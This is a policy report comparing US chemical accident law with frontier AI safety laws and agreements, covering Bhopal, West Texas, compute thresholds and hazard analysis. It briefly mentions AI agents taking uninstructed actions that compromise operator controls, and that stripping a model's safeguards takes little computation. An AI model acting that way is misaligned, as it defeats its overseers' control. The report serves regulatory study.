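# Chemical process safety reporting and investigation as a comparison for AI

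## How chemical accident law works and which AI rules it is compared with

Chemical process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that make, store or use dangerous chemicals. In the United States, a company whose plant holds enough of certain chemicals must by law study how the plant could fail, file a plan with the federal government and report serious accidents, which an independent board may then investigate. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have placed similar duties on companies that train the most capable AI models. Those companies must write down how they assess and limit catastrophic harm, and must report serious incidents to the government. The chemical duties are about thirty years older, so their weaknesses have had time to show.

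### From Bhopal to the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments

The US system began as a response to an accident in India. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a volatile and highly toxic liquid used to make insecticides, escaped as gas from a storage tank at the Union Carbide India Limited plant in Bhopal and spread over the surrounding districts. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, estimated that at least 1,750 people died, and probably as many as 2,500, and that 50,000 or more were injured. Indian authorities later counted more than 5,000 dead.

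Water reacts with methyl isocyanate and gives off a lot of heat, and that evening workers were washing out pipes connected to the tank. (Union Carbide later argued that an employee had let the water in deliberately.) Ayres and Rohatgi describe the plant's safeguards. The operating manual called for storage near 0°C, but the company had disconnected the refrigeration months earlier, apparently to save electricity, and the tanks usually stood at around 20°C. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, was down for maintenance. The flare tower, which burns it, was missing a section of pipe. A spare tank was almost empty, but its gauge showed it about a fifth full and nobody opened the valve to it. When the night shift arrived at 11 p.m., the pressure in the tank was at least three times the recommended level, and the supervisor and the control-room operator apparently thought the instrument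 was faulty. Most of the protective equipment existed but hardly any of it worked, and the US rules that came later deal with maintenance, training and written procedures at least as much as with hardware.

Americans had a particular reason to worry because Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. The company's US output was about 20,000 tonnes in 1980, while Bhopal produced 1,000 tonnes in its best year. In August 1985 a leak of a different pesticide ingredient from the Institute plant sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act required companies to tell state and local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they held and to notify them at once of a large release, but it left owners to decide how safely to run their plants.

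That changed after two explosions in Texas. In October 1989 a blast at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena killed 23 workers, and in July 1990 another at an ARCO chemical plant in Channelview killed 17. The Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, to finish a safety standard it had proposed that summer, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a companion rule to protect the public. The amendments also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, known as the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), to find out why accidents happen.

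OSHA issued its standard in 1992, and the EPA issued its rule in 1996. The CSB opened in 1998, and the first plans under the EPA rule were due in June 1999, fourteen and a half years after Bhopal.

### What OSHA, the EPA and the Chemical Safety Board each do

OSHA's Process Safety Management (PSM) standard protects the people who work at the plant. Its central requirement is a process hazard analysis. A team that includes engineers and at least one employee with experience of the process records how the process could fail, what the consequences would be and what the company must do about them. The company must update the analysis at least every five years and keep it for as long as the process runs. Employees may read it and OSHA inspectors may demand it, but it stays at the plant with the other PSM records.

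The EPA's rule, the Risk Management Program (RMP), covers many of the same plants and much of the same engineering. For the most hazardous processes the EPA took over OSHA's prevention requirements almost word for word, and a plant can use a single hazard analysis to satisfy both agencies. The difference lies in whom the EPA is trying to protect, namely the people on the other side of the fence. So the operator must also estimate how far from the plant a release could injure someone, coordinate with local emergency services, and file a document called a risk management plan with the EPA. (The names are unhelpfully close. The Program is the whole set of duties, and the plan is the document that the plant files.)

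The CSB, which has no part in these routines, investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes to companies, regulators and industry bodies. It cannot fine anyone or set safety standards for plants, but it can require companies to report accidental releases, and it issued a rule requiring this in 2020. OSHA and the EPA can impose fines and set standards, and they often investigate the same accident at the same time, looking for violations. Congress modelled this separation on the National Transportation Safety Board, which had long investigated crashes without punishing anybody, on the theory that people talk more freely to an investigator who cannot penalise them.

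Plants do not send their full hazard analysis to the government under either rule, though people who hold up chemical law as a model for AI often get this wrong. The risk management plan they file contains only a summary, including the date of the latest analysis, the method the team used, and the main types of hazard and safeguard. The working record, with its individual failure scenarios, the team's judgement of how bad each would be, and its recommendations, stays on site unless an inspector asks for it. An AI law that made developers submit their complete risk assessments to a regulator would therefore go further than chemical law. That might still be a good idea, but its supporters cannot cite chemical law as a precedent for it.

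The RMP rule has changed several times since 1996. After a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in April 2013, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and the EPA published stronger requirements in January 2017. EPA's *Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* describes what followed. Within about two months, two industry coalitions and eleven states had petitioned against the amendments, and the agency, by then under a new administration, postponed them to February 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the postponement in August 2018, but the EPA rescinded or modified some of the measures in 2019. It restored many of them in 2024. In February 2026, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), it proposed to cut the programme back again, including wherever no specific data show that the current rule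 has reduced or would reduce releases. The basic duties of 1996 remain, but later additions have changed with administrations, so anyone who cites the rule as a precedent should check which version they mean.

### The AI rules and their legal status in December 2026

This report compares chemical accident law with five sets of AI rules. The rules are aimed at frontier developers, companies that train models using more computing power than a very high threshold, which each law sets for itself. Most of the rules center on a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models.

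Only two of the five bind developers today. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026; according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, and must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within fifteen days as a rule and within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. ("Critical safety incident" is a legal term that recurs in the American texts with a different definition in each.)

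The other is the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

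New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish frameworks and all frontier developers to report incidents. But the reports are due within 72 hours and go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will have the power to write further rules.

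The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes much heavier regulation than California's. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit, the very largest would have to retain a federally licensed outside verifier, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations in this area, a clause aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

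The last example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is an agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It is not a law. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the document "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

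The accord at first had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines as 31 December 2026 for an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. A board committee meeting to review compliance is also an aim for 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

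Alongside the accord, three federal agencies issued guidance in October 2026 on incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance asks developers to preserve evidence and analyse root causes, and that it sets up channels for sharing near misses as well as incidents. The guidance defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Like the accord, the guidance is voluntary, but its content is closer to chemical practice than anything in the state laws.

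### Why chemicals, when most writers choose aviation or nuclear power

Writers on AI have mostly looked for precedents outside chemical safety. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and names aviation among the other technologies that researchers often compare with AI. Much of the nuclear literature is about arms races, secrecy and treaties. Hatz sorts it under four headings, one of which is domestic safety regulation, the subject here.

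Nuclear power and aviation have strong domestic safety regimes, but those regimes require permission in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before it runs. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify both the aircraft design and the airline before the airline can carry passengers. Nobody in the United States needs a comparable licence to train or release an AI model. A proposal borrowed from aviation therefore tends to depend on an authority that AI regulators do not have and that legislators have so far declined to give them.

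Chemical plants are regulated much more like AI developers. They need pollution permits, but no federal agency has to agree that a process is safe before the owner starts it up. The operator analyzes the hazards, estimates the worst case, writes the risk management plan and certifies that it is accurate. The EPA receives the plan but does not approve it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer likewise writes the framework and the state does not approve it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges in its opening findings that collective safety depends in part on developers "taking due care".

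There is a case for US law leaving so much of the safety work to operators, who know their plants best. Ayres and Rohatgi thought Bhopal had cast doubt on whether anyone can know enough about a complex chemical process in advance to make it totally safe, and on whether a public agency could regulate it effectively even if someone did. But operators also have the most to gain from finding their plants safe, and an AI regulator would mainly want to learn how well the law guards against that conflict of interest.

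Chemical sites far outnumber frontier AI developers, but regulators depend heavily on both for information. Roughly 12,000 sites fall under the RMP rule, from oil refineries to waterworks and cold stores, nearly all of them run by companies or local authorities. No agency could know each one well, so the EPA has to rely on what operators report. There are perhaps a dozen or two frontier AI developers worldwide, so in number they look more like the owners of nuclear reactors. Regulators still depend on them just as heavily, because nearly all the expertise, models and test results are inside the companies.

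Hatz also records a standard objection to the nuclear analogy, that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. This objection largely doesn't apply to chemicals, which also have many everyday uses, such as chlorine for disinfecting drinking water and ammonia for refrigerating food. The rules cover a plant because of how much of a chemical it holds in one process, much as SB 53 covers a developer partly because of how much computing it used.

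A more fundamental difference is that chemical hazards are better understood and easier to contain. Chlorine has known properties, sits in a tank, and can hurt people only as far as the gas spreads. Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training, and they may miss things. A thief who copies the model can run it anywhere. Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful despite such differences, because it is useful to learn that a successful policy would not work for AI. In the chemical comparison, the differences affect some duties more than others. Estimating how far harm could reach depends heavily on knowing the hazard beforehand and on its staying in one place. Keeping records, reporting near misses and letting an outsider investigate depend much less on those conditions.

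## Deciding which companies and activities are covered

A law that imposes these duties has to define who is subject to them. Chemical law uses a list of substances, and AI law mostly uses a threshold amount of computing. The choice determines which dangers the government learns about. The chemical list failed badly at West, Texas, in 2013, and the AI thresholds could fail in a similar way.

### Listed substances, threshold quantities and programme levels

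An owner can usually work out quickly whether the EPA's rule applies. The agency publishes a list of substances with a weight for each, called the threshold quantity, and the rule covers any process that holds more than that weight at one time. EPA (1994) put 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances on the original list. The flammable ones all had a threshold of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), while the toxic ones ranged from 500 to 20,000 pounds. The current version, EPA's *List of Regulated Substances under the Risk Management Program*, sets the threshold at 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous (water-free) ammonia, which farmers use as fertiliser and cold stores use as a refrigerant.

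OSHA's separate list for its workplace standard, *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)*, sets the same threshold as the EPA for anhydrous ammonia and a lower one for chlorine, 1,500 pounds. For methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal, OSHA's threshold is 250 pounds and the EPA's is 10,000. Part of that fortyfold difference may be because the agencies protect different people, but its size suggests that the thresholds depend on judgement as much as measurement.

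Both agencies apply their thresholds to the amount of a chemical in a process, not on the whole site. Tanks are counted together if they are connected or close enough for one accident to involve both. A standard one-ton container of chlorine holds 2,000 pounds, so one container exceeds OSHA's threshold but not the EPA's, and two connected containers exceed both. An owner can therefore avoid coverage by keeping less of the chemical in one place, and regulators have little reason to object because a smaller stock can do less harm.

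Some of the EPA rule's exclusions have little to do with danger. For example, a retailer that sells propane as fuel is exempt, but a factory that holds the same amount may be covered.

The EPA does not require the same work from every site. It sorts processes into three levels, and the preamble to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) gives the tests:

- Program 1 has minimal requirements. It is for processes that have had no accident with offsite consequences in the past five years and whose worst-case release would not reach a school, hospital or other public place.
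- Program 3 has the most requirements, nearly identical to OSHA's. It applies to processes that fall under OSHA's standard or belong to certain industries, such as oil refining, unless they qualify for Program 1.
- Program 2 applies to everything else. The EPA meant it largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses, and left out some of the formal procedures, such as those for managing changes to equipment.

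Whether a process qualifies for Program 1, the lowest level, depends on who a release could reach and on past accidents. If a release from a Program 1 process hurts people outside the site, the owner has to move the process to a higher level.

### What the list missed at West, Texas

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser, pesticides and farm supplies in West, a town of about 2,800 people. On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out in its wood-framed fertiliser building. About twenty minutes after the first emergency call, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016), the blast killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, and hospitals treated more than 260 injured people. It damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, including three schools, a 145-bed nursing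 home and an apartment block where two of the victims were. More than half of the damaged buildings had to be demolished. Insurance-related losses were about $230 million, and the company had $1 million of insurance.

The EPA already regulated West Fertilizer. The company kept far more anhydrous ammonia than the threshold, which put it in Program 2, and it had filed risk management plans in 1999, 2006 and 2011. Mother Jones' *Texas Plant May Not Have Been Inspected in Years, Despite Risks* (2013) describes the 2011 plan, in which the company reported 54,000 pounds of ammonia and gave as its worst case the escape of a full tank as gas over ten minutes. It listed equipment failure, overfilling, corrosion, an earthquake and a tornado as hazards, but not fire or explosion. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the company expected no deaths or injuries even in the worst case.

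Leaving fire out of the plan was at least arguable for the ammonia, since the EPA classes ammonia as toxic, not flammable. But the company also had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins, and no rule required the plan to cover it. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list or OSHA's.

The danger of ammonium nitrate was well known from explosions at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City in 1947, which each killed more than 500 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced how it still stayed off the list. The EPA considered it in the early 1990s, along with other reactive chemicals, but put off a decision because it had no adequate way to estimate the effects outside a plant. The agency did list high explosives, which do not include fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, but removed them in a settlement after their makers sued. OSHA considered adding ammonium nitrate in the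 late 1990s and shelved the idea in 2001, according to the CSB's *West Preliminary Findings*. The CSB urged both agencies in 2002 to cover reactive chemicals, but neither had done so by 2013.

In its final report on West, the CSB recommended that the EPA add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to the list. The Agricultural Retailers Association, a trade body for farm suppliers, argued against this in Feedstuffs, saying that a dry solid poses no "air release hazard", which is what the EPA's rule mainly covers, and that OSHA already had authority over how companies store it. The CSB had a good answer to the first point. The EPA had already treated a blast as a kind of release when it set its threshold for high explosives, which it based on the amount needed to produce a potentially lethal blast wave 100 metres away.

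The association was right that OSHA already had a storage rule for ammonium nitrate, but this does not help its case much, because OSHA had last inspected the West plant in 1985. Being on the EPA's list would not have guaranteed an inspection either, but it would have required the company to review the explosion hazard and include it in a plan that it filed. The CSB thought this would probably have made people more aware of the danger. The West volunteer fire department was likely unaware that the fertiliser could detonate.

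According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023), the EPA told the board in February 2023 that it intended to evaluate listing ammonium nitrate. The substance is still not listed. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) identifies fourteen issues that the agency's February 2026 proposal addresses, and adding substances to the list is not one of them.

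### The general duty clause

Congress had provided for dangerous substances that were not on the list. The general duty clause in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 applies to anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores a listed substance "or any other extremely hazardous substance". They must identify hazards using appropriate techniques, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release. The clause has no threshold quantity and does not require owners to file anything.

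Congress did not define "extremely hazardous" in the clause. A 1989 Senate committee report, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, describes the term as covering unlisted substances that cause death, injury or property damage through toxicity, reactivity, flammability, volatility or corrosivity. On that reading, the clause applied to the ammonium nitrate at West. The EPA could have used it to demand safer storage before the explosion or to cite the company afterwards, but did neither.

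The general duty clause is harder to enforce than a threshold. With a threshold, an inspector who finds 12,000 pounds of ammonia and no plan has found a violation. To enforce the clause, the agency has to show what a careful owner would have done, usually by pointing to industry codes and similar companies' practices. It also has to know the site exists, and owners who file nothing are hard to find. The CSB concluded that the clause was not enough by itself and that ammonium nitrate belonged on the list.

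### The AI thresholds

The AI laws use training computation instead of a list. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that a developer used to train a model. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Most of the laws also use a test based on money to determine who has the heavier duties.

| Rule | Training computation | Further test for heavier duties |
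|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | None, but the Commission can designate models below the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
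| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
| White House accord | None | None; it applies to the six companies that signed |

The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act has no financial threshold. According to Rep. Trahan's office, every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model it deploys and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo the yearly audit.

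These tiers resemble the EPA's programme levels, but they depend on the developer's revenue, whereas the EPA's lowest level depends on whether a release could reach the public. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended this approach in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone. Sparing startups is reasonable, because a yearly audit costs a small company proportionally more, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A similar revenue test would have exempted West Fertilizer, a small-town business, from the heavier duties.

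The money tests also miss developers that spend heavily but earn little. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework and no audit. It would also stay there under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which use only a revenue test. Legislators could close this gap in the federal bill by replacing "both" with "either", though they would then probably want to raise the revenue figure.

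The EPA's rule moves a Program 1 process to a higher tier after a serious incident, but none of the AI laws does the same with developers. They could easily adopt such a provision, which does not depend on knowing in advance how dangerous a model is.

### Does computation measure hazard?

Quantity measures danger well for a single chemical, because more chlorine means a larger toxic cloud. It works across different chemicals only because the EPA first sorted them by how harmful they are. The threshold is 500 pounds for phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War, and 20,000 pounds for chloroform. AI laws apply one threshold to every general-purpose model without first sorting models by how harmful they are.

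They also leave out specialised models. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. SB 53 uses nearly the same definition. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside this definition, however much computing it used and however useful it was for designing a pathogen. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data as a precaution, but no frontier AI law required them to. Such models are the closest parallel to ammonium nitrate, because experts already know about the danger but it falls outside the legal category.

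General models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but the amount needed for a given capability falls quickly. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, which performed about as well on many tests as that year's leading American models. The standard estimate, based on the size of the model and its training data, is that training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

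Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by counting some distilled models as frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million.

The main argument for a high threshold is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models. A government that watches those models gets early warning, and defenders have a year or two to prepare before smaller models catch up. This is a good reason to have the threshold but a weaker reason to have no rules below it, because a small model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous even if a larger model could do so earlier.

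The FRONTIER Act requires the official in charge to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, but the official may only raise them. More efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, because developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computation. Cheaper hardware lets more companies cross the threshold without being at the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The official could act only on the second of these, and lowering the threshold would take a new Act of Congress. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting in January 2027, on whether to update the definitions.

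Changes made after the original training are another difficulty. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) towards a model's total computation, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. It is less clear what happens when a second company fine-tunes someone else's model. If the original computation counts towards the newcomer's total, a university group that made a small adjustment to a large open model could become a frontier developer. If it doesn't, a company could remove the model's safeguards, which takes very little computation, without taking on any obligations. The European Commission's guidelines take a middle course, under which a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, far more than removing safeguards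 takes.

The thresholds in the table do not count any of the computation a model uses while answering, although developers can often get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer. They also do not count the tools a developer connects to the model. Chemical law has trouble with combinations too. Some substances become dangerous only when mixed with others, which was part of the CSB's complaint about reactive chemicals.

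The American texts cover models that a company keeps for its own use more fully than the EU's rules do. The EPA's rule covers stored chemicals whether or not they are for sale, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act likewise cover a developer once it starts training a large enough model. Under SB 53, large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer must report catastrophic risks from that use. Under both texts, however, the public report on a new model is due only when the developer deploys it. The EU's duties depend on a model being placed on the European market, so they mostly do not cover models used purely for internal work.

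### Combining a threshold with a general duty

Even so, a computing threshold has advantages. Before training starts, a developer can calculate the number of operations from the number of chips and the length of the run. Tests of the model's abilities must wait until training is at least partly done, and developers and regulators may disagree about the results. A threshold also keeps costs down because thousands of small companies do not have to prove that their models are harmless. It need not measure danger precisely if its only purpose is to decide which models deserve a closer look. Covering a harmless large model gives its developer some extra paperwork, which is a less serious error than missing a dangerous model.

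When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he warned that relying on size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and imposes no general duty on developers below it.

A general duty for AI could be fairly narrow. It might apply to any developer, whatever the size of its model, that knows or has good reason to know that the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The developer would have to assess that danger and take reasonable steps to limit it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would suit this duty, though it now applies only to models above the threshold. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a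 single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through one of several routes that include weapons and cyberattacks.

The main objection is uncertainty about what the duty requires. The owner of a tank can look up a published safety standard for storing ammonia, and an inspector can check the tank against the same standard. AI has far fewer such standards, so a small developer might not know which steps are reasonable until a court decided, and some developers would avoid useful work in biology or security. A duty that depends on what a developer knows could also discourage testing, which is why the words "good reason to know" matter.

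The EU's power to designate individual models avoids some of these problems. A developer below the threshold has no extra duties until the Commission designates its model, and then it knows that they apply. The Commission can consider evidence other than computation, including what the model can do and how many people use it. For AI, designation seems a better first step than a general duty alone, at least until courts have engineering standards to apply. But a regulator can only designate a model it knows about, and developers below the threshold do not have to tell it anything. It would need its own testers, or reports from outside researchers, to find the models worth designating. It would also have to be willing to act before an accident, as the EPA was not at West despite having ample legal power.

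## Analysing the hazards before an accident

Chemical plants covered by the law have to work out what could go wrong through a process hazard analysis. Several later duties depend on this analysis, because an owner cannot report or repair a weakness that nobody has noticed. SB 53 and the EU code of practice also require AI developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they contain much less detail about how to do it, and neither requires developers to track each finding until someone has dealt with it.

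### What the OSHA standard requires

The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online copy of the standard, requires the employer to start by writing down how toxic and reactive each chemical is, what happens if materials mix by accident, the maximum amount the plant will hold, and the safe limits for temperature and pressure. The employer also needs diagrams of the pipes and instruments.

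The employer then chooses a method that suits the complexity of the process. The standard lists six methods and allows an equivalent. In a what-if study, the team asks questions such as what would happen if a pump stopped. With a checklist, the team compares the plant with a list of known problems, and a third method combines the two. In a failure mode and effects analysis, the team records how each piece of equipment could fail. To build a fault tree, the team starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The sixth method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which is common for complex plants.

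The team must include engineers, an employee who knows the process, and someone who knows the analysis method. The employer must also consult employees and their representatives about how it conducts the analysis. This is partly a matter of fairness, but operators also know things that engineering drawings don't show, such as which gauge sticks and which alarm everyone ignores.

Whichever method it uses, the team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the existing controls, the siting of the plant, and human factors such as fatigue or confusing displays. One of the most useful parts of the standard requires the team to consider what would happen if the controls failed. At Bhopal the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare were all out of action on the same night, and a team that had counted them as protection would have missed the danger.

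The employer must decide what to do about each of the team's recommendations, draw up a written schedule, finish the work as soon as possible, tell the affected workers, and document how it resolved each recommendation. An employer may reject a recommendation, but OSHA expects a written reason, for example that the team got a fact wrong or that another measure would protect people equally well.

Every five years, a team with the same mix of skills must update the analysis and check that it still matches the process. OSHA let employers phase in their initial analyses, with a quarter due by May 1994 and all of them by May 1997, but employers had to justify their order of priority. An AI law could phase in the duty in the same way, although AI models change so quickly that five years between updates would be far too long.

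### One line of a HAZOP

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. The team divides the process into sections, such as a length of pipe or a tank, and writes down what each section is supposed to do. It then combines a short list of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than") with properties such as flow, pressure, temperature and level to find possible deviations from what was intended. "Reverse flow", for example, may mean that a chemical runs back into a tank where it doesn't belong. The team skips combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse level". For each deviation that could really happen, it records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed.

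Suppose that a depot stores propane in a large tank and refills it from road tankers. Liquid propane expands as it warms, so the operator should stop filling at about 80% of the tank's capacity. One line of the depot's HAZOP might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | Filling line from the road tanker to the storage tank |
| Intention | Fill the tank to no more than 80% |
| Property and guide word | Level, more |
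| Deviation | Overfilling |
| Causes | Gauge sticks and reads low; driver leaves the hose unattended; tank held more than the paperwork showed |
| Consequences | Liquid expands until it fills the tank; relief valve opens; propane escapes and may ignite |
| Existing safeguards | Level gauge; operator watching the gauge; relief valve |
| Action | Fit a high-level alarm, separate from the gauge, that also closes the filling valve |
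| Owner | Maintenance manager |
| Date | 31 March 2027 |

The depot's three safeguards are weaker than they look. The operator relies on the gauge, so if the gauge sticks, the first two fail together. The relief valve keeps the tank from bursting by letting propane out, which is the release the team wants to prevent. Writing the safeguards next to the causes makes these weaknesses easier to see.

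The depot's maintenance manager should install the new alarm and then add it to the list of equipment that staff test regularly, because the alarm could fail too. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London and caused a huge explosion that injured more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and its separate high-level switch didn't work because nobody had fitted the small padlock needed to hold the switch's test lever in the right position.

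A full study of a large plant contains hundreds or thousands of such lines and can take the team weeks. Its quality depends on who takes part and how tired they are, and a careless team can fill in every column without learning much.

### Reviewing a change before making it

Even a good hazard analysis goes out of date when somebody alters the plant. At Flixborough in England in 1974, workers removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had properly designed. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

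OSHA's standard covers this under "management of change". Before altering chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. The employer must also inform the affected workers of the change and train them before they start up the altered process. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification as the old one. If the change is big enough to alter the written safety information, the employer must also do a safety review before putting the chemicals into the process.

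The hard part is noticing a change. If the propane supplier starts sending tankers with faster pumps, the operator has less time between the alarm and an overfull tank, even though the depot's own equipment is the same. A manager who thinks of change only as new equipment on site could easily miss this.

### Asking whether the hazard can be removed

A high-level alarm makes overfilling less likely, but the site still holds just as much propane. In 2024 the EPA added a duty to the RMP rule that makes some owners consider whether they could reduce or remove the hazard itself. The current text, in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), calls this a safer technology and alternatives analysis. It applies to refineries and chemical manufacturers with Program 3 processes, so the propane depot would be outside it, but the depot is still a convenient example. The team must consider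 four kinds of measure, in this order of preference:

1. Inherently safer technology or design, which means using less of the chemical, replacing it, using it under milder conditions or simplifying the process. The depot could keep a smaller tank.
2. Passive measures, which work without power or human action. The depot could cover the tank with earth to protect it from fire.
3. Active measures, such as the alarm and automatic valve.
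4. Procedural measures, such as a filling checklist.

The action in the HAZOP line is third on this list. It can still be a reasonable choice, because the rule allows owners to combine measures, but the team would have to record that it had considered the first two.

Most plants covered by the duty only have to consider and document the options. A smaller group must also assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable, then adopt at least one inherently safer or passive measure, or an equally protective combination of other measures. This group consists of plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant that the rule covers, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make high-octane petrol, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last analysis. EPA counted 662 such plants in 2023. They must comply by 10 May 2027, though EPA has proposed dropping most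 of these duties for existing plants.

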